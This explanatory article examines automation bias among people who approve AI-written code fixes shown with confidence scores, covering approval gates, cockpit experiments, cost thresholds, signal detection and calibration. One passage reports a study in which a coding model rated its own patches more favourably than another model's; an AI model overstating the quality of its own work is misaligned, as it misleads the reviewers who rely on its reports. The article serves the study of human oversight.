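# Automation bias when people approve AI-proposed code fixes that carry confidence scores

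## How an AI-proposed fix reaches a human reviewer

Software teams now use AI tools that search existing code for faults, write a fix, and attach a confidence score, a number or grade that rates how sure the tool is. The fix takes effect only after a person accepts it. This rule, called an approval gate, is meant to keep people in charge of what goes into the software. Researchers who study people working with machines have long worried about automation bias, which is giving a machine's advice more weight than the available evidence justifies, usually by checking less. A confidence score could reduce this bias by helping a busy reviewer find the doubtful fixes, or it could make the bias worse, because the reviewer might take a high score as a reason not to look.

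### Patches, diffs and pull requests

A program's code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every earlier version. A programmer or a tool proposes a change to the code by preparing a patch, or fix. Reviewers see the patch as a diff, which lists the changed lines with a minus sign before each line removed and a plus sign before each line added. In a small example from Greptile's *Anatomy of a Review*, the documentation of a commercial AI code reviewer, the diff removes the line `const data = fetchData()` and adds `const data = await fetchData()`. Without `await`, the program continues before the data has arrived. Someone who knows the language can check this change in seconds. Most diffs are longer, and whether they are correct often depends on files that the diff does not show.

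The patch reaches the reviewer in a pull request, which is a request to merge a change into the main code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. An author opens the pull request, and the author or a tool picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the changes and comment on particular lines, the author revises the code, and the reviewers accept or reject it. Teams review code to catch defects, but also to spread knowledge of the code and share responsibility for it.

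When an AI has written the patch, the reviewer loses an author who can explain why a line is there. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Among those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing came in and who answered the question, 49% said authors now fail to explain or justify a change more often than they used to, and 26% said less often.

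### Why passing the tests is not enough

Before a person looks at the patch, the tool usually runs the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* distinguishes two sets of tests for a fix. One set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is gone. The other, the regression tests, passes before the change and should still pass afterwards if the patch has not broken something unrelated. For a security hole, the test for the fault can be an actual attack. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for security patches, runs the attack on the old code to confirm that it works, applies the patch, runs the attack again, and then runs the ordinary tests to check whether the patch broke anything else.

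Passing a test is evidence only about the inputs tested. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SWE-ABS* from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the official fix first converts the password to text. The project's test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written patches passed without the conversion. They would have failed with a password stored as a number.

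The fault can also lie outside the diff. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another Django case, in which the task was to change how a function called `escape()` formats the text it returns. A second function, `urlize()`, takes that text and has to undo the formatting before it processes web addresses, so the official fix changed both. An AI agent named Trae changed only `escape()`, and the tests checked only `escape()`. A reviewer reading Trae's diff would have found nothing wrong in the lines shown, because the mistake was the missing change to `urlize()`.

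Both examples come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that AI developers have used to grade their coding tools. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches by 30 leading AI agents that had all passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, which gives an estimate of just under 20% for how common such patches are. That share may be too high, because a strengthened test can check for behavior that nobody asked for. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, examined 55 Django patches that they had labelled wrong, mostly because the patches failed these tests. For 32 of them, an AI judge found that the original problem report may not require the behavior that the failing test checks. But the stronger tests also miss some wrong patches. Three of the 55 had passed every test,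 and the researchers found them only by comparing the patches with the official fixes. The leading agents in Yu's sample also date from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

Human reviewers are stricter than the tests, partly because they also judge code quality. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers (the people who decide what enters an open-source project) review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of those that had passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Their verdicts were also noisy. They accepted only 68% of a comparison set of human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

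An AI-written security patch can keep the program running but leave the vulnerability open. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), a study of such patches, 10.3% did this and 24.8% were fully correct. Regression tests alone would not catch the insecure patches, so a team also needs a test that tries the attack or a reviewer who understands it.

All of these count as bad patches at an approval gate, where a patch is bad if it fails to fix the fault, breaks something else or adds a new weakness, even if it passes the tests.

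### Claude Code Security as a worked case

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for security holes and proposes fixes. Claude reads a repository, traces how data moves through the program and reports suspected vulnerabilities, which Anthropic calls findings. It then tries to prove or disprove each finding to filter out false alarms. The remaining findings get a severity rating, so that teams can start with the most important ones, and go onto a dashboard. There the team can read each finding, inspect a suggested patch and approve the fix. Each finding also gets a confidence rating because, according to Anthropic, these problems are often hard to assess from source code alone. Anthropic says that "Nothing is applied without human approval."

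Anthropic announced a confidence rating "for each finding", and a finding is a claim that a vulnerability exists. It announced no rating for whether the suggested patch fixes the vulnerability without doing harm elsewhere. A tool could be right that `escape()` needed changing and still propose Trae's patch. Because reviewers see the finding, its rating and the patch in the same place, and have to decide on the patch, they could easily read the rating as covering the patch too.

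Later descriptions still apply the confidence rating to the finding. The product became Claude Security, and a public beta opened on April 30, 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Security to Counter AI-Powered Exploit Surge* (2026) described the rating as a response to security teams that wanted high confidence in the alert, meaning fewer false positives. Anthropic's *Claude Security* described severity and confidence ratings as a way to give teams a short, ranked list of findings.

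Anthropic retired that version on November 23, 2026. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists the contents of each finding in the replacement, including its severity, the evidence, how the attack would work and why Claude believes the finding. It does not list a confidence rating. The approval gate remains, and Anthropic warns customers that Claude can make mistakes and that they should review every patch before applying it.

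A separate version, which runs inside the company's coding tool on the customer's own machine, still reports a confidence for each finding and also checks the patch. According to Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, one AI agent drafts the patch in a scratch copy of the repository. A second agent runs the project's tests, if there are any, and reads the diff for new problems. The user receives the patch only if the second agent concludes that it addresses the finding, adds no new vulnerability and otherwise leaves the program's behavior unchanged. If not, the user gets a short note explaining why there is no patch. If the code has no tests, the patch comes with a note pointing that out. The user applies each patch by hand, and Anthropic advises a separate pull request for each.

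In this version, the patch has no score of its own, but the reviewer sees only patches that another AI agent has passed. Each one therefore arrives with an implied favorable verdict. This screening should remove some bad patches, but it could also leave the reviewer feeling that the checking is done.

### Tools that score the pull request itself

Greptile's AI reviewer scores each pull request as a whole, from 0 to 5, based on the number and severity of the problems it found, the complexity of the change and how well the code fits patterns in the rest of the project. Each score comes with a recommended action, such as "Merge" for 5/5 ("Production ready") or dealing with the feedback first for 3/5.

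The score's stated purpose is to help reviewers decide where to spend their time. In its buyer's guide, *AI Code Reviews*, Greptile calls the score "not a rubber stamp" and adds that a high score means only that the tool found nothing concerning. That warning is sensible, but it fits poorly with a table that advises merging changes that score 5/5. By Greptile's own figures for the third quarter of 2026, 83% of pull requests scored 4 or 5, and these took a median of 1.3 hours to merge, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The gap is not evidence that the scores are right, because a team that follows the advice will merge high-scoring changes sooner whether or not they are sound. Customers can also let the tool approve 5/5 pull requests itself. This feature is still in beta, and Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* recommends it only for low-risk changes.

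Renovate, an older kind of tool, opens pull requests that update the outside packages a program relies on. The risk is that a new release contains an unannounced change that breaks the program. Renovate's *Merge Confidence* badge runs from Low to Very High and draws on the age of the release, the share of the package's users who have adopted it and how often their tests passed after updating. The exact formula is private, but the badge reflects what happened to other people who made the same change. A grade from an AI reader lacks that basis, because a newly written patch for one company's code has no such record.

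### How much there is to review

These scores are attractive because reviewers are short of time. In the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown in size. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* that CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it gains from the finding that human reviewers cannot keep up.

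The study by Newman and colleagues supports the same conclusion and was not sponsored by a review vendor, but it covers a single company, and three of its four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding products. In their survey, 56% of developers said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted writing began, while 22% said it had become easier. Overly large changes had become more frequent for 60% and less frequent for 13%. Reviews less thorough than the developer wanted to give had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%.

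In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before accepting it. But 58% said that they understand the intent of such code and not every detail, and another 11% said that they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests, Kerner writes. For those 11%, the approval adds little to the test results.

### The argument for the approval gate

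Anthropic's promise settles who has the last word. It leaves open whether the person with the last word can tell a good patch from a bad one, and that is what the gate needs if it is to protect anyone. For a gate with a confidence score, the argument that it does so has four premises:

1. The score separates good patches from bad ones.
2. Reviewers use the score well, looking harder where it is low without ceasing to look where it is high.
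3. Reviewers can find the faults that remain.
4. They keep doing so over many approvals.

Therefore, approval by a person is real oversight.

Vendors do not state the argument in this form, but a product that shows a score and then asks for approval relies on something like it. A reviewer could in principle ignore the score and still provide oversight by continuing to read every patch closely, but few will do so at the volumes developers report. Once reviewers use the score to decide where to look, a score that doesn't separate good patches from bad ones will direct them to the wrong patches, and their skill at finding faults won't help with the patches they skim.

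## Automation bias and how it differs from justified trust

Psychologists first studied this kind of skimming in aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wanted to know what happens when a computer monitors the instruments for the pilot and is sometimes wrong. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues used the term for the errors people make when they treat a computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut; in this case, the pilot stops scanning the gauges because the computer normally reports any problem.

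That definition covers only mistakes, so it misses a reviewer who approves a patch unread and happens to get a good one, even though the habit is the same as when the patch is bad. The broader definition, which counts any excess weight given to the advice, includes this reviewer, but applying it requires working out how much weight the evidence justifies.

### An experiment with an imperfect monitor

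In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that separates the effect of a computer aid from ordinary inattention. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

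These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was actually 94%.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it, because it helped them with the ordinary events. The aid is worth having if every event matters equally, but probably not if the six unannounced events are engine fires.

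In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member or showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference to either kind of error. Students told in training that they must verify did no better than those told that they could. Only training about the errors themselves helped, cutting the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but these students still missed unannounced events as often as before.

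The participants were students doing a laboratory task, and they could check a gauge in a second. A code reviewer has more reason to skip the check, because checking a patch takes minutes or hours and may not show whether the patch is correct.

### Commission and omission errors in code review

A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, such as following a wrong instruction. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as missing an unannounced event. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives a programming example of each: accepting a duplicated routine, and failing to notice a missing handler or test.

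Suppose an AI tool recommends merging a patch that adds a function for checking email addresses, but the project already has one. A reviewer who approves the patch because of that recommendation makes a commission error. The reviewer makes an omission error if the patch also opens a file without handling the case where the file doesn't exist, and they miss this while working through the tool's list of problems, which leaves it out.

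Commission and omission errors often occur together at an approval gate, because a missed problem usually ends in the approval of a bad patch. For example, the agent Trae's Django patch changed `escape()` but left `urlize()` alone. A reviewer who approved it because of a high score would be acting on wrong advice, and would also have missed `urlize()` because no tool mentioned it. The distinction still matters for prevention, because reviewers have to test the tool's claims to avoid commission errors, but have to look in places the tool made no claim about to avoid omission errors. A score doesn't help them find those places.

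### Complacency and attention

Complacency is a related failing in which people monitor an automated system too little, and so notice its failures late or never. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task gets the least attention because it seems to need the least. While the machine works, looking away has no bad consequences, so people learn to do it more. When the machine is a decision aid, the same inattention produces omission and commission errors. People sometimes never look at the contrary evidence, or look at it without taking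 it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and these errors among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure complacency.

Skitka's scenario studies support the idea that people often fail to look for other evidence. In one of them, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to seek out other evidence rather than from discounting it.

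This is encouraging for designers of review screens, but the students had no other task, and the gauge readings were already in front of them. A code reviewer often has to find the contrary evidence in a file that the diff does not show.

### Anchoring, saving time and algorithm aversion

Other habits, such as anchoring, can produce the same hasty approval. In anchoring, a first number or opinion influences a later judgment. A colleague's remark that a patch looks fine can anchor a reviewer as easily as a machine's score can, even if the reviewer reads every line. Automation bias depends on the advice coming from a machine, and it usually appears as less checking. An experimenter can separate the two by telling half of the reviewers that a colleague gave the score and recording which files each reviewer opens.

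Skimming to save time differs from both automation bias and justified trust. A reviewer with twenty patches and an hour left will skim them all, whoever wrote them, and bad patches will get through. If the reviewer would skim human patches with an equally good record just as quickly, the skimming is not caused by the patches coming from a machine.

In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people give a machine's advice less weight than the evidence justifies, and so reject advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on the subject, connect it with the view that the machine's advice is inferior. Under-reliance, at least, is common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, faked videos, hotel reviews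 and other subjects. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

People do not always defer to machines, so nobody should assume automation bias without measuring it. The stubbornness in these data may not be aversion to algorithms, since people also discount advice from other people. It may also be weaker when people review code fixes. The people in these data had already formed an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the patch and its score together, without having formed an answer first.

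### When a reviewer should approve

Calling an approval biased presupposes some standard for what an unbiased reviewer would do. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived such a standard for computer programs that sort cases into two classes, and it applies equally well to a person. Let p be the probability that the patch is good, given everything the reviewer knows. Let C_bad be the cost of approving a bad patch and C_reject the cost of rejecting a good one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Approving then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_bad, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × C_reject. Approving is cheaper when

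p > C_bad / (C_bad + C_reject).

With costs of 9 and 1, the threshold is 90%. If p is 95%, approving costs 0.45 on average and rejecting costs 0.95, so the reviewer should approve. If p is 80%, approving costs 1.8 and rejecting 0.8, so the reviewer should reject the patch even though it is probably good. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

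The threshold depends on the patch. For a patch that corrects the wording of a help page, accepting a bad patch may do about as much harm as rejecting a good one, which gives a threshold of 50%. For a patch that changes how users log in, accepting a bad one might do 99 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which gives a threshold of 99%. Reviewers who use a single cutoff for a whole project, such as merging everything that scores 5/5, ignore this difference.

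Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong with security fixes. C_reject should include the harm from leaving a hole open when a good fix is rejected. If attackers are already using the hole, C_reject may be as large as C_bad, in which case a patch with a 60% chance of being good is worth approving.

Trust in a tool is justified when p, estimated from the evidence, is above the threshold. That evidence includes the tool's record on similar patches. It also includes the tool's confidence score, to the extent that the score separates good patches from bad ones. A reviewer shows automation bias when the tool's advice raises their estimate of p more than this evidence supports, or leads them to skip a check that was worth making.

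### Why the approval rate proves nothing

Suppose a tool writes 100 patches, of which 97 are good. A reviewer who approves 97 may still have rejected good patches and approved bad ones. The table compares two such reviewers with a third who approves everything, using the costs of 9 and 1.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad patches stopped | Good patches rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
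| A | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 97 | 0 |
| B | 97% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 97 | 30 |
| C | 100% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 97 | 27 |

Reviewers A and B have the same approval rate, but A makes no mistakes and B does more harm than C, who approves everything. Two other measures distinguish A from B. The catch rate, the share of bad patches a reviewer stops, is 100% for A and zero for B. The wrongful rejection rate, the share of good patches a reviewer rejects, is zero for A and about 3% for B. A company can get its coding agents' approval rate from its logs, but to measure the other two rates it has to learn which patches were bad, either by tracking patches after review or by planting bad ones.

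The same problem arises in experiments. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether the AI was right in those cases.

A low catch rate does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have missed the same faults without seeing a score. The reviewer may also have lacked access to the evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists accessible cues as one condition for detecting a problem, and a diff without `urlize()` fails that condition. Comparing catch rates on the same patches with and without the machine's advice can show bias. Skitka's experiment included this comparison for the unannounced events, so the gap between 2.44 and 0.18 is good evidence. It did not include one for the wrong instructions, because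 students without the aid received no such instructions.

### Telling patches apart and being willing to approve

A reviewer who lets more bad patches through after a score appears may have become worse at spotting them, or may simply have become readier to approve. Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two changes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. For code review, the bad patch is the signal. The formulas that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives for checking AI-assisted work then become

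d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful rejection rate)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, the ability to tell good patches from bad. It is zero for a reviewer who rejects both equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, and a higher value here means the reviewer is more willing to approve.

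A hypothetical reviewer stops 80% of bad patches and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 2.1 and a c of 0.2. After the team adds a confidence score, the reviewer stops 60% of bad patches and wrongly rejects 3% of good ones. The d′ is still 2.1, but c has risen to 0.8. The reviewer can tell good patches from bad ones as well as before but is more willing to approve. If the catch rate had fallen to 60% while wrongful rejections stayed at 10%, d′ would have dropped to 1.5, as one would expect from less careful reading.

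These measures require many bad patches. The function z is infinite at a catch rate of 0% or 100%, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of patches. With only three bad patches, that correction gives reviewer C a d′ of 1.4, even though C approved every patch and so did not distinguish good ones from bad.

The best criterion depends on how good the tool is, so a change in c is not necessarily a bias. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best criterion. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer should reject a patch when what they see in it is at least β times as likely to come from a bad patch as from a good one. β is the ratio of good patches to bad, multiplied by C_reject / C_bad. If 97 in 100 patches are good, C_bad is 9 and C_reject is 1, then β is 3.6, so a vague doubt is not enough to reject.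 If only 80 in 100 are good and the costs are the same, β is 0.44, and the reviewer should approve only when what they see is more than 2.25 times as likely to come from a good patch as from a bad one.

Reviewers of a better tool should therefore approve more readily. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches a similar result for machines that give a yes-or-no verdict, where the best human policy is to use a different criterion for each verdict. A careful reviewer should lean toward a good tool's advice. The fault is to lean further than the tool's record warrants, or to become less able to tell good fixes from bad ones.

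*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell automation bias from justified trust. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, either alone or with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with explanations and signs of uncertainty. People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation showed no significant shift. Greater knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent the shift.

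Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, which may be too strong. The people who worked alone were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.2, so the recommendations moved the people who received them closer to neutral. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The experiment shows that advice can change which errors people make while their accuracy stays the same, and a team that tracks only accuracy would not notice the change.

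### When approving unread is rational

When 97 of 100 patches are good and the threshold is 90%, approving every patch unread is better than rejecting every patch. But the reviewer can also read a patch before deciding, so meeting the threshold isn't enough to justify approving everything unread.

Reading patches before approving them is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes, so a reviewer who cannot find the faults gains nothing by reading. Suppose three of 100 patches are bad, approving a bad patch wastes nine hours of work, and rejecting a good one wastes one hour. If a reviewer reads all 100, stops two of the bad patches and wrongly rejects one good one, reading saves 18 hours and wastes one, a gain of 17 hours, or about ten minutes per patch. If a patch takes longer than that to read, approving it unread is the better choice. If a bad patch wastes 100 hours instead, the gain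 is about two hours per patch, and reading is nearly always worthwhile.

So the objection holds where mistakes are easy to undo and reading is slow or finds little, provided that the reviewer has good grounds for the 97% figure. Those grounds are easy to lose, because the figure came from people checking patches. If everyone stops reading, the team may learn that the tool has got worse only when something breaks. The average may also hide a much lower figure for one kind of patch, such as security fixes. Reading a random sample that includes extra patches of the risky kinds would keep the estimate current in a fraction of the time needed to read everything.

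However, people sometimes stop checking without good reason. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a model to score how efficiently people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, yet participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. That result depends on how the model scores efficiency, but it counts against the idea that people who look less at a reliable machine are simply being efficient.

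Approving patches without reading them stops no bad ones, even when doing so is rational. If a team accepts the reviewer's reasoning for some class of patches, it could drop the approval requirement for that class and get the same software, without a record suggesting that someone had checked the patches.

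## What a confidence score on a patch measures

A team that wants to read some patches closely and wave others through needs a way to tell them apart, and a confidence score looks like one. But a score of 90% means little until someone says what is 90% likely. For an AI-written fix, it could be any of four claims:

- The fault is real.
- The patch passes the tests.
- The patch is correct.
- A maintainer would merge the patch.

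The rating in Claude Code Security was about whether the fault is real. The other three claims are about the patch, but their probabilities can still differ widely.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The researchers collected 212 accepted changes to open-source projects that later turned out to contain a defect. In one, a contributor changed how Pytest, a testing tool for Python, recognizes a separate Python installation. The new method looked for a marker file that installations made with conda, a popular package manager, didn't have. Users ran into the problem 23 days later. The researchers gave the original tasks to eleven AI models without mentioning the later defects. On average, 60.7% of the models' patches passed the original tests, but only 14.8% also avoided the defect. When the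 researchers described the defect to the models, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, so their main difficulty was noticing it.

A score that correctly gave a patch a 61% chance of passing the tests would be 46 points too high as an estimate of the chance that it both passes and avoids the defect. The gap should be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Patel and colleagues chose only tasks on which the original developer had made a mistake.

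A maintainer's decision to merge a patch is another standard. In METR's experiment, maintainers' acceptance rate for AI-written patches was about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, according to The Decoder. Merging can also be a laxer standard than correctness, because people merge code they have not examined. Li, Zhang and Hassan found in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) that 58.2% of agent-written pull requests in a sample from mid-2025 had no explicit review. A tool that learns to predict merging therefore partly learns what reviewers let through. If reviewers then approve patches because the tool scored them highly, its scores will look more accurate even if the patches are no better.

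### How tools produce a score

A language model writes a patch one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token it computes a probability, given the tokens before it. The cheapest confidence score averages these probabilities, usually as logarithms:

average log-probability = (1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Suppose a patch has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 99%. The average is high, but the model would produce exactly that text only 37% of the time. Neither number is the probability that the patch works, because there are many ways to write a correct patch and likely text can be wrong. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that nothing a model computes while writing an answer gives the probability that the whole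 answer is correct. In their tests on short questions, the average ranked answers much better when it included only the tokens of the answer itself, not the formatting and explanation around it.

That is a problem for patches, because most of their tokens are routine. Missing code is a bigger problem, because it has no tokens that could have a low probability. For example, Trae changed `escape()` but omitted the necessary change to `urlize()`.

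A tool can also prompt the model to output a confidence score with its patch. This works with any model, including the many commercial ones whose token probabilities are unavailable. However, the scores tend to cluster on a few values. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch tested produced only eight different scores across 10,705 answers, so there are few places to set a cutoff.

A tool can have the model attempt the same task several times and use the agreement between attempts as the score, instead of asking the model how confident it is. If nine of ten attempts produce the same answer, the score is 90%. Two correct patches can look quite different, so for code, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the ten attempts overlapped in short runs of text. Ten attempts take about ten times as much computation as one, which is impractical for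 an agent that works on each patch for a quarter of an hour. High agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If it misreads the bug report the same way every time, a wrong patch will get a high score.

Many tools have a second AI call read the finished patch and judge it. Greptile's score from 0 to 5 is broadly of this kind. The judge is often the same model that wrote the patch, and it may favor its own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of being correct on average, and gave patches by Google's Gemini 3 Pro a 51% chance. But Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own, so models don't always favor their own work.

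A trained predictor learns from cases whose outcome is already known. Alves and Vermeersch trained a simple one, with 2,305 parameters, that reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer and outputs a probability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) instead uses the model, the software around it and features of the task, including its tests and reference solution, to predict whether a coding agent will solve the task. A benchmark supplies both the tests and the reference solution, but a team facing a new fault has no reference solution.

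Zhang and colleagues use past outcomes to score confidence, without training the model or reading its internal state. Their method records the confidence the model stated on each earlier task and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the method finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. If the model states 90% and succeeded in 30 of those 50 cases, the share is 60%. The method then shows the model past cases, asks for a revised number, and averages that number with the share to get the final score.

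### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a confidence score is. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of patches that are good. If the scores are well calibrated, nine in ten patches scored 90% are good. Discrimination is how well the scores separate good patches from bad ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the patches into groups with similar scores, and compare the average score in each group with the share of patches that were good:

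ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |average score in group g − share of good patches in group g|

N is the total number of patches, n_g is the number in group g, and the sum runs over all groups. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. An ECE of 0.10 means the groups' scores are off by ten percentage points on average.

Many studies measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every good patch scores higher than every bad one, and 0.5 means that the score ranks them no better than chance.

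The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Let pᵢ be the score of patch i, written as a fraction, and let yᵢ be 1 if the patch is good and 0 if it is bad. Then

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and lower is better. If all patches in a group have the same score, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (n_g / N) × (score of group g − share good in group g)². Despite its name, this is a calibration error, and zero is best.
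- Resolution = Σ (n_g / N) × (share good in group g − share good overall)². It measures discrimination, and higher is better.
- Uncertainty = share good overall × share bad overall. No scoring method can change it.

### Two perfectly calibrated tools

Suppose two tools each score the same 1,000 patches, of which 900 are good. Tool A gives every patch 90%. Tool B gives 800 patches 98% and the other 200 patches 58%.

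Tool A is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the patches it scored 90% are good. Tool B is also perfectly calibrated. Of its 800 high-scoring patches, 784 (98%) are good and 16 are bad. Of its 200 low-scoring patches, 116 (58%) are good and 84 are bad.

Suppose a reviewer has time to read only 200 patches and recognizes every bad one they read. Tool A's scores don't help the reviewer choose which patches to read, and 200 chosen at random will include about 20 of the 100 bad patches. With Tool B, the reviewer can read the 200 low-scoring patches and find 84.

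The table adds a Tool C, which sorts the patches into the same two groups as Tool B but gives them 60% and 20%.

| Tool | Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Bad patches in the 200 the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | about 20 |
| B | 98% or 58% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 84 |
| C | 60% or 20% | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 84 |

Tool C is badly calibrated and has the worst Brier score of the three, but it directs the reviewer to the same patches as Tool B. Once the team has learned how such patches turn out, it can easily turn Tool C into Tool B by replacing 60% with 98% and 20% with 58%. Relabeling can't help Tool A, because it gives good and bad patches the same score. Calibration still matters when the reviewer compares a score with a threshold, such as the 90% that applies when approving a bad patch is nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Tool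 C's uncorrected scores are all below 90%, so a reviewer using that threshold would reject every patch.

Real scores show the same pattern. In the tests by Alves and Vermeersch, a small model answered about 81% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, which looks respectable, but it barely ranked right answers above wrong ones, and a 50% cutoff would have accepted nearly every answer. The trained predictor was far more useful for finding wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 0.88, yet its ECE was 0.22 and its Brier score was 0.16, no better than that of a constant score. The tests used questions rather than patches, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

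A low ECE also becomes easier to achieve as tools improve. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), agents found the right files to change in 93.5% of the Django tasks. Because success was so common, a predictor that always gave the same number was nearly calibrated. The study therefore reported other measures alongside ECE. If 97% of a vendor's patches are good, the vendor could label every patch "97%" and truthfully advertise excellent calibration.

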